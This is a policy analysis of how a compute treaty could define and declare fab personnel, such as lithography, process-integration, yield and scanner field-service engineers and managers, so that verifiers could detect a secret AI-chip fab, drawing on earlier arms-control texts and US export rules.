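The controls that the US imposed on China's chip industry in October 2022 restricted people as well as goods. *US Drops New Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, described the limits on people as an "immense restriction on US person activities". A "U.S. person" can be a company or an individual, and American citizens remain U.S. persons when they work abroad.

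The version in force in August 2026, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, does not mention a single occupation. It requires a licence for certain activities connected with factories that make advanced chips, if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of a group of countries that includes China. The rule applies to people who:

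- authorise the shipment or transfer of certain items
- deliver those items
- service them, which includes maintaining, repairing and refurbishing them.

The items, such as some foreign-made machines, fall outside the ordinary American export regulations. The rule therefore prevents Americans from helping a Chinese fab obtain or maintain equipment that the government could not block directly.

This list of activities fits a field-service engineer well. If she repairs an etch machine in an advanced fab, she is servicing it, whether her employer calls her a customer engineer or a technical consultant. A process integration engineer may never authorise a shipment, deliver a machine or repair one, so the rule's wording appears not to cover her work, although other American controls may limit the technical information she can share.

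Officials had broader wording available. For nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and for some military-intelligence work, the same section prohibits "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the activity without a licence. Applied to chips, that phrase would clearly have covered the integration engineer. It would probably have covered the fab's cook as well. The government chose narrower wording for chips and then narrowed it further with exclusions:

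- Administrative and clerical work, such as arranging shipments or preparing financial documents, does not count.
- Assembly, testing and packaging do not count as production unless they change the chip's technology level.
- Individuals are exempt when they work for a company with its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country, unless a company from China or another restricted country owns the majority of it.

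The exclusion for clerical work would be useful in a treaty because it removes many people who could not help run a secret fab. Copying the packaging exclusion would be riskier, because the treaty would then leave out the specialists who join AI processors to their high-bandwidth memory.

The exemption for certain employers suits export controls but not declarations. In the regulation's example, a freelancer can work for an American company without a licence, but needs one to do the covered work for a company based outside the approved countries. The US government can regulate the American company in other ways. But a verifier trying to identify the people who can run a fab has no reason to leave some out because of their employer.

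Two smaller features are worth copying. For some types of equipment, the licence requirement applies even when the supplier doesn't know whether the factory makes advanced chips. A treaty could likewise treat a fab of uncertain capability as covered until the state provides evidence otherwise. People can also ask the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, for an advisory opinion on a particular fab. The treaty's technical body could do the same for jobs that are hard to classify, so that states could settle them before filing.

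Under the rule, license applicants must specify the activities in which the "U.S. person" is engaged, according to the copy of the licensing instructions on CustomsMobile. A name list could require a similar description, such as "adjusts exposure and focus on lithography tools", which an inspector could check by watching the person work.

Wording this specific needs regular updates. The government amended the section five more times between October 2022 and January 2025. A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, added controls on the design and fabrication of advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Drafters should therefore work from the latest text. A list of duties fixed in a treaty's main articles would be hard to update this often, which is another reason to put the list in an annex.

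### Wording for a compute treaty

The table applies the four definitions to the same invented people to make the differences easier to see. The wording of the definitions is adapted to a fab.

| Person | "Associated with" the fab (Iraq) | Total staff (biological forms) | "Facility personnel" (chemical inspections) | Authorises, delivers or services equipment (US rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process integration engineer on the fab's payroll | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
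| Tool maker's engineer, on site for four months to repair machines | Probably | No, but perhaps in the contractor estimate | Probably, while on site | Yes, unless her employer makes her exempt |
| Lithography engineer who retired last year | Yes | No | No | No |
| Supplier's executive who approves the shipment of a tool | Possibly | No | No | Yes, unless her employer makes her exempt |
| Bookkeeper at the fab | Probably | Yes, as support staff | Yes | No |

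Only the wording used for Iraq covers the retired engineer, but it probably covers the bookkeeper too. The American rule leaves out the bookkeeper because it covers people based on what they do. It misses the integration engineer only because the activities it lists concern equipment, and a treaty could list different ones.

A workable definition could combine parts of all four texts: *a declarable person is anyone who, within the look-back period, has performed an annex-listed duty at a covered fab on the state's territory or under its jurisdiction or control, whoever employs them*. The look-back period, which is the number of years for which a state must still report people who have left a role, replaces the unlimited "formerly" used for Iraq. The list of duties follows the American approach, and the link to a facility comes from the chemical and biological conventions. "Under its jurisdiction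 or control" comes from the biological forms, which use it for facilities outside the reporting state's territory.

This definition would also apply to a secret fab, because a covered fab is any fab able to make the chips the treaty monitors, whether or not the state has declared it. A state that hid the fab would therefore commit a separate violation for each specialist it left off the list. A single defector might enable the verifier to prove one of these violations before anyone had located the building.

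The jurisdiction clause needs more care when a company from one state runs a fab in another. The host state would have to report the staff because the fab is on its territory. The company's home state might argue that it does not control the fab, so the treaty should settle the point. Requiring both states to report would duplicate some work, but the verifier could compare the two reports, and a false one would need the cooperation of both governments.

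The definition works with any of the three forms of declaration. None of the earlier texts uses a post list, but the biological forms contain one part of it, the organisation diagram, and Resolution 1441 contains another, the right to request names. A treaty could also combine forms by requiring yearly headcounts for every role and names on request for a few. The drawbacks in the table below include risks to listed people, such as recruitment by foreign intelligence services.

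| Form | What it reveals | What it costs | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name list | Who performs each declarable role, where and since when, and who has left | The most work to compile and update, and the greatest risk to the people listed | Whether someone in the fab is on the list, whether someone seen elsewhere should be in the fab, and whether the list contradicts earlier ones |
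| Post list | How the fab divides its work and how many posts it has, with names only for the posts that the verifier selects | Disclosure of the fab's organisation, which may be commercially sensitive, and a deadline for answering requests | Whether a selected post has a real holder who does the work. Tracing a person seen elsewhere requires names that the state deposited in advance |
| Headcount return | The number of people in each role at each site, and staff turnover if the state also reports joiners and leavers | Little, since employers already hold the figures and the state names nobody | Whether the number of people in a role at a site matches the return. It cannot trace an individual, and without figures for joiners and leavers it misses transfers when the fab hires replacements |

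## Choosing among lithography, process-integration and yield engineers

If a treaty defines declarable personnel by duties listed in an annex, its drafters still have to choose those duties. A large fab has hundreds of engineers, and if the annex covered them all, verifiers could not tell whose disappearance should worry them. The strongest candidates for a shorter list are lithography engineers, who print the circuit patterns; process-integration engineers, who make the manufacturing steps work together; and yield engineers, who find out why chips fail.

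### Four tests for a declarable role

Neither the earlier treaties nor the AI proposals include a method for choosing among these jobs, so this report proposes the four tests below. A negotiator could reasonably weigh them differently.

1. Output: could a secret fab make a useful number of AI chips with nobody doing this job? If it could, the state can leave the job unfilled and the declaration will reveal nothing.
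2. Scarcity: how many people can do the job, and how long does it take to train another? A state can easily hide the loss of someone it can replace in a month.
3. Knowledge: would a holder know that an undeclared production line exists? Everyone inside a hidden fab sees the machines, though some may believe that their government has declared it. People who stay behind at the declared fab can also be witnesses if they see recipes, masks or colleagues leaving for a site they have never heard of.
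4. Agreement: would two inspectors, working separately, list the same people? Drafters could find out by asking two inspectors to classify the same 100 employees of a willing fab, then rewriting any duty on which they often differed.

A job can score high on one test and low on another. A receptionist at a hidden fab might know a good deal about it but be easy to replace. An etch specialist might be almost irreplaceable but know only about her own machines.

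Much of the public evidence comes from job advertisements. These describe fab work in more detail than most other public sources, but they set out what an employer hopes to find in a candidate, so a request for five years' experience does not show that the work takes five years to learn.

### Lithography engineers

Lithography engineers keep the printed pattern at the right size and in the right place by controlling dose (the amount of light that reaches the resist), focus and overlay (how closely a new layer lines up with the layers beneath it). A*STAR's *Lithography Process Lead Engineer, FAB, IME* (2026), a job advertisement from a Singaporean research agency, also lists matching one tool to another and finding out why a measurement has drifted. When a fab brings up a new process, lithography engineers expose test wafers at many combinations of dose and focus, measure the lines, and choose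 settings that still work when both drift slightly.

How fine the pattern can be depends on both the machine and the engineers. The relation, known as the Rayleigh criterion, appears in ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA*:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that the numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The coefficient k1 stands for everything else in the process and has a physical limit of 0.25. According to ASML's *Pushing k1 further*, engineers push it towards that limit by changing the angle and shape of the light that hits the mask and correcting the mask's pattern.

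An immersion tool, which holds a film of water between the lens and the wafer, uses 193 nm light and has a numerical aperture of 1.35. If its engineers reach a k1 of 0.28, the smallest feature it prints is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm. A less skilled team that reached only 0.40 would get 57 nm from the same machine. An extreme-ultraviolet tool with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, an aperture of 0.33 and a k1 of 0.32 prints features of about 13 nm. Skill cannot close the gap between the two tools, because even at the physical limit the immersion tool would print 36 nm.

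In these examples, the smallest feature is half the distance at which lines repeat, so 40 nm means 40 nm lines with 40 nm gaps. A fab without extreme-ultraviolet tools must pattern a layer several times to get finer lines. In the simplest version, it prints one set of lines, narrows them and prints another set in the gaps. Matching the 13 nm result would take at least three such passes, and each new set has to land accurately between the lines already there. If the gaps should be 20 nm wide, a 4 nm overlay error leaves 16 nm on one side of a line and 24 nm on the other.

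A secret fab would quite likely have to work without extreme-ultraviolet machines, since only ASML makes them and a state would struggle to divert one unnoticed. If the annex listed "extreme-ultraviolet lithography engineers", it would miss that fab's entire lithography team, even though the team would have more alignment work per layer than one that uses those machines. The annex should therefore define the role by what the engineer controls, whatever tool she uses.

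The role easily passes the output test, because a fab that cannot print the pattern makes no chips. On scarcity, A*STAR asks for seven to ten years of hands-on experience, as does the American tool maker Applied Materials in its job advertisement *Lithography Process Engineer IV* (2026). Both employers were looking for experienced staff, so these figures don't show how soon a junior engineer becomes useful. Companies told the US Bureau of Industry and Security that training takes one to two years, which is probably nearer the minimum.

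Inspectors should be able to agree fairly easily on who does lithography work, since they can watch who changes the exposure settings. Lithography engineers are less reliable as witnesses. One who stays at a declared fab might notice that a machine or several colleagues had gone, or wonder why her manager wanted her settings adapted for a tool she had never seen. But she might notice nothing if the state built the hidden line with separate machines and recruits.

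### Mask correction and the approval of new masks

*VPEvolve*, a paper on automating mask correction, describes how lithography engineers do this desk work. For each process node and layer, they write a recipe that controls how the correction software alters the mask. They then look for hotspots, places where the printed shape would come out wrong, and often add local rules that were not among the original options. Experience can also mislead them, because what they learned from a successful change may no longer hold once the rest of the recipe has changed.

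*VPEvolve* (2026) gave a large language model the process manuals, layout-analysis tools and feedback from commercial software, and had it edit the recipes. It was tested on cases derived from FreePDK45, an academic design kit for a 45 nm process, with ten runs of the commercial software per case. Those layouts are far coarser than the finest layers of an AI chip, and a new fab would still have to produce its own manuals and measurements. But work done entirely on a computer is probably among the easiest in the fab to automate, so the treaty's technical body should review this duty more often than the others.

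The definition proposed earlier covers duties performed "at a covered fab", which could exclude desk work done elsewhere. A mask-correction engineer may sit in an office 100 kilometres away or work for a separate company that makes the masks. The definition should say "at or for a covered fab".

These engineers and the people who approve their work are well placed to notice an undeclared product. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports a 2024 interview with someone experienced in hardware manufacturing, who said that many people at the manufacturer would by default know about a change to an existing chip's mask. The standard process leaves a paper trail and requires several layers of sign-off, which software enforces, and physical tests check the chips for anomalies.

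Suppose a state also made AI processors at a declared fab that produces chips for cars. It would need new masks, and each set would have to go through those approvals unless the state bypassed the normal procedure. If an outside company made the masks, some of its staff would know about them too.

This evidence comes from a single anonymous interview about how companies normally behave, and a government could order a company to behave differently. It could set up a separate approval route with a few trusted people, although whoever ran the approval software might then notice the exception. The interviewee was also describing changed designs, whereas a secret fab that copied an existing chip could order duplicate masks, which might attract less attention.

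*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of how to establish that nobody has tampered with a chip between design and manufacture. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends layering several, with the most effort going to the most critical chips. The treaty should likewise treat mask approvals as one source of evidence among several. The annex should cover the engineers who correct masks and those who approve them for use.

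### Process-integration engineers

Process-integration engineers decide the order of the manufacturing steps and what each step must deliver for the next to work. Intel's *Ocotillo Technology Fabrication Senior Process Integration Engineer*, a job advertisement for a site in Arizona, describes this as designing, developing and optimising the sequence of steps. The work starts long before production. According to Intel's *LTD Semiconductor Process Integration Engineer*, engineers in its development group design, run and analyse experiments to create the next generation of transistors. For example, an engineer might give half the wafers in a batch a slightly thicker film, then compare the two halves when the wafers are finished weeks later. Once the process is in production, integration engineers also manage new product introduction, the first runs of a new chip design through the fab.

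A secret fab that copied a process already running in a declared fab would avoid much of the invention, so it would need fewer integration engineers than one that developed its own. It would still need some, because copying a process is itself integration work. A copy of a TSMC advertisement in Jobright's *Process Integration Engineer jobs in United States* lists "technology transfers from a mother fab" among the duties. A mother fab is the plant whose process other plants copy. TSMC's *Principal Process Integration Engineer* requires three years of experience in technology transfer or in matching processes and tools. Companies need this experience because two machines of the same model can give slightly different results, and those differences add up over hundreds of steps.

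The evidence on scarcity is mixed. Intel asks for at least five years of relevant experience on leading-edge processes, but TSMC advertised a *Sr Process Integration Engineer* job in Phoenix that required only a master's degree and one year in an engineering role. So the job title alone doesn't identify people who are hard to replace.

TSMC may be able to hire less experienced people because it can train them beside experts. TSMC's *Module Equipment Engineer (Taiwan-US Rotation)* offered jobs maintaining machines at the Phoenix fab to people with no prior experience. These were equipment jobs, which may be easier to learn than integration. Still, a state could train a secret fab's staff in the same way, but only if it already had a working fab. The trainees would have to spend months in the declared fab, where they should appear in the records, and then leave.

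Integration engineers would be unusually good witnesses. TSMC's *PIE* calls for experience leading improvements throughout the flow, from the transistors to the wiring above them. Someone with that experience would probably recognise a complete AI-chip process. If a declared fab supplied the process to a hidden one, an integration engineer would very likely have to prepare the transfer, so at least one person still at the declared fab would know that another line existed. She might not know where it was or whether her government had declared it.

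Some engineers with this title see less of the process. The principal engineer in Phoenix needed experience with the source and drain, the two ends of a transistor that current flows between. Someone who worked only on that part of the process would know little about the finished chip.

The difficulty with declaring process-integration engineers is agreeing on who counts as one. Inspectors cannot watch someone integrate a process as they can watch someone adjust a lithography tool, because much of the work consists of meetings, experiments and decisions about other people's steps. Companies also define the role differently. Intel's Arizona advertisement, for example, puts integration inside a yield engineering team. Even so, leaving this role out would weaken a treaty most, because a fab needs integration engineers whether it invents a process or copies one, and because their work puts them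 in a position to know about a transfer. The annex can reduce disagreement by naming specific decisions that these engineers make, such as changing the order of steps.

### Yield and defect analysts

When a fab brings up a new process, its early wafers may contain few working chips or none. Yield and defect analysts find out which step is responsible. TSMC's (2026) job posting for the yield department of its Arizona fab lists finding the sources of defects, planning how to reduce them, installing inspection equipment and working with the engineers in charge of individual steps. Intel's *Defect Reduction Engineer* describes work at the end of the production line, where analysts use electrical tests and images of failed chips to trace a fault to its cause.

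A simple formula shows how much this work can matter. If defects land at random and independently, a chip with area A on a wafer with D defects per square centimetre has A × D defects on average. The chance that it has none is:

yield = exp(−A × D)

A large AI chip of 8 cm² has a yield of 45% at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and just under 2% at 0.5. Defects often cluster, which leaves more chips without defects than the formula predicts, but the yield of a large chip still falls steeply as defects increase.

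A company with a 2% yield would soon go bankrupt, but a government that wanted secret AI chips might accept the waste, and it could then leave the analysts at their declared fab. How well this would work depends on how many chips the government wanted. The table assumes 32 chips per wafer and a secret fab that processes 1,000 wafers a month.

| Chips wanted | Wafers at 45% yield | Time | Wafers at just under 2% yield | Time |
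|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | about 110 | 3 to 4 days | about 2,700 | under 3 months |
| 100,000 | about 7,000 | 7 months | about 171,000 | 14 years |

The objection holds for 1,600 chips. The state would lose a few months and a lot of wafers. To make 100,000 chips, it would have to build a fab many times larger, which would need more machines, power and staff and would be harder to hide.

The state could also redesign the chip to better tolerate poor manufacturing. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a 1 cm² chip has a yield of 61%, so eight small chips would waste much less silicon than one large one. However, small chips need more connections between them and therefore more packaging work. Designers can also let a chip switch off its faulty parts.

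However, the formula describes only random defects. If a contact in every chip misses the wire beneath it, no chip works, and processing more wafers doesn't help, so someone has to find the fault. A state that sent no yield analysts to its secret fab would have to give this task to the integration or lithography engineers, which is a good reason to define the role by duty rather than by job title.

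Yield engineers can learn a lot about what a fab produces. Micron, the American memory-chip maker, expects its yield enhancement engineers to analyse inspection and electrical-test data every day. If a declared fab sent half-finished wafers to another site, one of these engineers might notice batches that started production but never reached final testing. Samsung Austin Semiconductor's *Defect Reduction Engineer* attends meetings about new products and presents their inspection plans, and so would normally hear about a new chip early.

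The scarcity argument for listing yield engineers is weaker, because fabs of all generations need to find defects. In 2026, TSMC's Japanese subsidiary advertised a yield job in Kumamoto with almost the same duties as the one in Arizona. The subsidiary's first fab makes older kinds of chips, so similar skills exist well beyond the most advanced plants. Inspectors might also disagree about where yield analysis ends and process integration begins. Yield engineers should be on the list, but they should be the first of the three groups to be dropped if negotiators insist on a shorter one.

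### Etch, deposition and measurement engineers

Such a short list leaves out many people a fab needs to operate. A TSMC advertisement for process engineers in Arizona lists nine areas of work, and lithography is only one of them. The others are etch, cleaning, polishing, measurement, three forms of deposition, and diffusion, which uses heat to spread atoms into the silicon or grow thin layers on it.

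Etch engineers have the strongest claim to a place on the list. During bring-up, they look for settings that remove one material, spare the one below and leave straight walls. According to *DANA* (2024), a paper on AI agents for industry, an etch recipe involves dozens of machine parameters, and a poor recipe can erode the mask, distort the pattern or make the plasma unstable. The paper also describes these experts as scarce, but it presents software meant to spread their knowledge, so the researchers had some reason to emphasise the shortage.

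Software may already reduce a fab's dependence on these experts. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) describes a method for generating plasma-etch recipes, compares it with senior and junior engineers, and reports that it reached the target ranges within five rounds of adjustment. This would help a secret fab that knew what result it wanted, but it would help much less with faults that arise between steps. Integration is therefore likely to be harder to automate than tuning a single step.

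Leaving these engineers off the list weakens detection less than their importance suggests. A secret fab needs all of its skills at once, so the verifier doesn't have to notice every group. Moving the etch team unnoticed achieves little if the state cannot also move the lithography and integration engineers. A longer list does improve detection, however. If, for illustration, the verifier had an independent 5% chance of noticing each engineer who left, it would have a 40% chance of noticing at least one of 10 and a 72% chance of noticing at least one of 25.

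The annex can recover part of this benefit by covering certain duties instead of whole departments. In a fab without extreme-ultraviolet tools, deposition and etch often create the finest lines. The fab coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film, then etches away the original line, leaving two narrower ones. The engineers who control these steps do part of the job that an extreme-ultraviolet tool would otherwise do, so they belong on the name list with the lithography engineers. Those who etch or coat less demanding layers can stay off it, though a headcount return could include them with little extra work.

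Measurement engineers don't need a separate entry. They set up the instruments for a new process and confirm that the readings are reliable. Many of the people who act on those readings will already be on the list. For example, A*STAR's lithography engineer uses instruments that measure line width and overlay, and TSMC's yield analysts in Arizona install and maintain inspection tools. Someone who only keeps an instrument calibrated knows less about the process and is probably easier to replace.

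### Why titles are a poor guide

Declarations based on job titles would miss some people who should be declared and include some who should not. One TSMC advertisement covers nine kinds of process engineer, so a state could report 200 "process engineers" without revealing whether any of them worked in lithography. Another is for a "Senior Process Engineer" who works with the device, lithography, etch and thin-film teams on joint development. This work is close to process integration, but the title doesn't include the word "integration".

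Adding a speciality to the title helps only a little. TSMC's *Senior Process Engineer* in lithography also develops new processes, takes part in integration, and supervises the installation and maintenance of machines. Simplify's title *Engineer II* is even less informative. The holder is responsible for a critical part of the process and needs to understand overlay control, but a verifier who searched a staff list for lithography titles would miss them.

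The same title can also cover unrelated work. Applied Materials' lithography engineer develops quantum devices, while Skyworks' *Lithography Process Engineer* works on conventional lithography at an American maker of radio and other analogue chips. Neither job description mentions AI chips. Some companies also combine roles that others separate. Intel's *NM Process integration and defect reduction yield engineer*, for example, covers both integration and defect work for chip wiring and advanced packaging.

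These advertisements come from only a few companies, and employers may write them loosely. They still show the problem, because a single company uses one title for different work and different titles for similar work. It is easy to give an engineer a new title, but harder to change her duties if the secret fab depends on them.

### Draft definitions

The annex could list these duties:

1. Patterning: setting, changing or approving the dose, focus or alignment with which a fab prints a layer; correcting a mask's pattern or approving the mask for use; or setting the deposition or etch steps that split or multiply a printed pattern.
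2. Process integration: setting or changing the order of manufacturing steps, or the results that one step must deliver for another; transferring a process to another production line; or preparing a new chip design for production on an existing process.
3. Yield and defect analysis: using inspection, electrical tests or failure analysis to find which step makes chips fail, or deciding how the fab will correct it.

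The definitions exclude people who only run a machine at settings someone else has fixed. They apply regardless of title, degree or pay grade. If someone performs duties from two groups, her entry should list both. Inspectors who disagreed about whether she is mainly an integration engineer or a yield analyst would then not have to decide whether the state had omitted her.

The treaty also needs a rule for part-time work, such as covering anyone who performs a duty on at least ten working days in a year. That threshold is low enough to stop a state from dividing one job among three engineers and declaring none of them, but it would exclude an engineer who filled in for a colleague one night. For duties that involve changing machine settings, the treaty could instead cover everyone whom the fab authorises to make those changes, because authorisations would be easier to check than days worked.

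The table applies the draft to some of the advertised jobs.

| Advertised job | Declarable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineer, TSMC in Arizona | Depends on the area | Lithography counts as patterning, while cleaning does not appear in the annex |
| Senior Process Engineer working across teams, TSMC in Arizona | Yes, if she sets what one step must deliver for another | Process integration under another name |
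| Engineer II, advertised on Simplify | Yes, if she adjusts alignment at a covered fab | Patterning |
| Lithography Process Engineer IV, Applied Materials | No, unless the site counts as a covered fab | Develops quantum devices |
| Lithography Process Engineer, Skyworks | No, unless the fab could make monitored chips | The duties match, but the fab probably does not |
| Yield engineer in Kumamoto, TSMC (2026) | Depends on the fab | The duties are almost the same as in Arizona |

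The last two rows show that duties alone cannot separate an AI-chip engineer from someone who does similar work on older chips. The treaty has to distinguish them through its list of covered fabs. Memory plants are a harder case. Intel's *Litho Process and Equipment Engineer* worked at a plant in Dalian, China, that made flash memory, which stores data. She was responsible for both machines and processes, so her duties would probably count as patterning. But an AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is a different product. Whether she would be declarable depends on whether the annex covers every advanced memory fab or only those able to make high-bandwidth memory.

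## Whether to list tool field-service staff and fab managers

The draft annex lists three duties, all performed by people who develop or adjust a manufacturing process. It therefore leaves out most field-service engineers and fab managers, though a fab needs both.

### Servicing a lithography scanner

A scanner, the machine that projects circuit patterns onto wafers, arrives at the fab in pieces. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that an extreme-ultraviolet model contains more than 100,000 parts. Field-service engineers assemble the machine, connect it to power, cooling and gases, and align the light source, the optics and the moving table that carries the wafer. To calibrate it, they expose test wafers, measure how far each pattern landed from its target, and enter corrections until the machine meets its specification.

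Once the scanner is in production, the engineers return for preventive maintenance. They clean it, replace parts before they fail and repeat some of the calibration. When they repair it, they start with error logs and test exposures, and they often have to calibrate it again at the end because a replacement part rarely sits exactly where the old one did.

A fab's own staff can do some of this work, such as daily upkeep and small corrections based on overlay measurements. The tool maker's spare parts, software and knowledge of the design are much harder to replace. Under a service ban, ASML's Chinese customers would lose maintenance, software updates and spare parts, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades worldwide in 2025, a quarter of its sales.

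### How long a fab can manage alone

The immersion scanners in Chinese fabs need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it on site, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Estimates of what would happen without ASML vary:

- The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects the machines to deteriorate sharply within a year, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025).
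- IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts the decline in yields at 12 to 18 months.
- FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports a service ban, claims that Huawei's machines could be obsolete within a few years.

These are forecasts, and two of the three come from organisations that want tighter controls. They are also about different outcomes, since a scanner can lose accuracy long before it becomes useless.

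Chinese fabs have coped with the restrictions imposed so far. Fortune (2024) reported that after the American controls of October 2022, US tool makers began withdrawing staff from China and ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers. SMIC still used American machines to make the processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in 2023. But this was only a partial test of how fabs manage without foreign service staff, because Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines.

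Some fabs have since bought components abroad and had third-party engineers upgrade their scanners on site, according to Fudzilla. ASML itself is not allowed to improve overlay accuracy or raise throughput by more than 1% when it services these machines. The upgrades show that people outside ASML can do some of its work, but not that they could keep a scanner running for years without ASML, since it could still maintain many of the machines. TrendForce relayed an unconfirmed report of a mishap during an attempt to reverse-engineer an ASML scanner.

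A small secret fab would need less service than these fabs do. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that one immersion scanner could make at most 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. It also reports that a 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and that an immersion scanner must repeat about a dozen of them two to four times. That comes to roughly 100 passes per wafer, so a fab that processes 1,000 wafers a month would need about 1.2 million passes a year, half of one scanner's theoretical maximum. Allowing for downtime, the fab might need only two or three scanners and four to six maintenance visits a year in total.

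A fab could finish a short production run without those visits. The 1,600 chips in the earlier example would take less than three months even at a 2% yield. Making 100,000 chips at a 20% yield, the low end of estimates for SMIC's 5 nm process, would take about 16 months. By then, poor maintenance would probably have started to reduce the fab's output.

Installation is much harder to avoid than routine maintenance. If the state took a scanner from a declared fab, someone would have to dismantle, move, reassemble and recalibrate it. The treaty should therefore cover installers and movers first, with routine maintenance staff as a useful addition.

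### Which service work to declare

Installing and moving scanners passes the output test, and specialists are scarce because ASML supplies nearly all immersion scanners. The American Enterprise Institute puts its share at 90% of shipments, and Tom's Hardware puts it at 98.7% of the market. Inspectors should also be able to agree on who does the work, because each job involves a particular machine on particular dates.

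Field-service engineers meet the knowledge criterion best. They know the address of every scanner they repair, and an engineer who has visited a dozen fabs would probably recognise an unusual one. A foreign engineer who works on a Chinese fab also goes home afterwards, where she could describe it without a Chinese official present.

A US bill already defines service work. The House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China and some other countries. It defines servicing as work done "in-person or remote", including installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting.

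That definition suits a ban, but it is too broad for a name list because it would include someone who answers a routine question by telephone. A narrower fourth duty for the annex could read:

*Scanner service: installing, dismantling or moving a lithography scanner; replacing parts of its optics, light source or wafer table; restoring its calibration after such work; or training others to do any of these, on site or remotely.*

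The definition should cover training, because a state could use one foreign instructor to prepare its own crew. It should also cover remote work. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* describes customer support engineers using AI to diagnose machines, which may eventually reduce the number of people needed for a repair.

This duty should apply to any immersion or extreme-ultraviolet scanner, wherever it is installed, even though the other duties apply only at or for covered fabs. SMIC has tested a scanner designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm production, so a fab's declared process does not show what its machines can do. For the same reason, the American Enterprise Institute wants export controls to depend on a tool's technical performance instead of the buyer's stated purpose.

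Engineers who service etch, deposition and measurement tools can go in a headcount return instead of the name list. These tools are also essential, but most of the process engineers who use them are left off the name list too, and adding every tool maker's staff would make it much longer.

### Who should declare a visiting engineer

Under the definition proposed earlier, the host state must already report everyone who performs a listed duty at its covered fabs, but it is also the state most likely to hide a fab. If only the employer's state reported, a country with its own tool makers would face no outside check. Both states should therefore report each service job.

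Suppose an engineer named Han Ji-won lives in South Korea and works for a Dutch tool maker. From 3 to 14 March 2028, she replaces part of a scanner's wafer table at Fab 2 in China. The Netherlands reports the job using the company's travel, service and spare-parts records, and China reports it using the fab's entry logs. Both reports give her name, her duty, the dates, the site and the scanner's serial number.

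| Dutch entry | Chinese entry | What the verifier should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 2, 3–14 March | Fab 2, 3–14 March | Nothing, unless other evidence conflicts |
| Fab 2, 3–14 March | Fab 2, 3–7 March | Where was she for the other seven days? |
| An address that is not a declared site, 3–14 March | No entry | What is at that address? |
| No entry | Fab 2, 3–14 March | Did she work without her employer's knowledge, or did the fab record the wrong person? |
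| No entry | No entry | There is nothing to ask |

China could not safely omit the visit unless it knew what the Netherlands would report. The cross-check would fail if Han and the fab both lied to her employer, or if she spent an afternoon at another site while both records placed her at Fab 2.

If ASML records where each returned part came from, the verifier could also compare those records with the reported visits. In 2025, the company reused 90% of the parts that came back from the field and its factories, according to its *Strategic report*.

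South Korea would not need to file a third declaration, though its border records could help settle a dispute. Han's contract might be with a Korean subsidiary, so the treaty should define the employer's state as the one where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. Citizenship would be a poor basis for reporting, because when ASML's American staff stopped serving Chinese customers, colleagues with other passports could still service many of the same machines.

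Double entry also needs some legal protection. According to IO+, China adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A fab might argue that reporting a visit breached its service contract. The treaty should require its parties to exempt declarations from such laws. Entries should also leave out the fault that Han repaired, since competitors would learn about the fab's difficulties from records of frequent breakdowns.

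The method works only if the two governments are independent enough of each other. China might doubt that the Netherlands would report an American violation, because the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an extreme-ultraviolet scanner to China under American pressure. But the Dutch government has also rejected the MATCH Act as an infringement of its sovereignty, according to IO+. This suggests some independence, though refusing an American demand is easier than exposing a secret American fab.

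For Chinese-made scanners in China, the employer's state and the host state are the same. SMIC has been running one since September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, which also describes an unconfirmed report of five Chinese-made immersion machines. By comparison, ASML supplies about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. If the number of Chinese-made scanners grows, double entry will cover a shrinking share of China's industry, and the verifier will have to rely on inspections and its own intelligence.

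Third-party engineers are a more immediate gap, because they may have no foreign employer to report them. Some may have learned the work at a tool maker, so the tool maker's state should also report people who left scanner-service jobs during the look-back period. This would not reveal where they went, but it would give the verifier names to check against the host state's list.

A ban on servicing would remove the cross-check that double entry provides. The MATCH Act as introduced would bar licences for servicing equipment in the Chinese facilities it covers. A later version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), still requires a licence, but its servicing clause no longer requires that the licence be refused. If ASML's engineers left, the verifier would lose outside witnesses who regularly enter Chinese fabs, as well as China losing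 their help.

Chinese companies might also learn to do without foreign service engineers if a treaty banned them. Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* discusses the argument that these companies would learn how to build scanners by having to maintain them. A compute treaty would do better to permit licensed service at declared fabs and use the licences to check both states' entries.

### Managers as signatories

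Fab managers are easy to find on an organisation chart, so two inspectors would rarely disagree about who they are. Three kinds of manager matter most:

- The plant head is responsible for the whole site, including its budget and staff.
- Production planners decide how many wafers of each product to start and when.
- Module managers run the engineers and machines for one type of step, such as lithography.

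A fab's plant head, planners and module managers would probably all notice a transfer of staff or unfinished wafers to a secret fab. The plant head would have to explain the missing staff, the planners would notice if wafers left the site, and the module managers would have to cover the work of the engineers they had lent.

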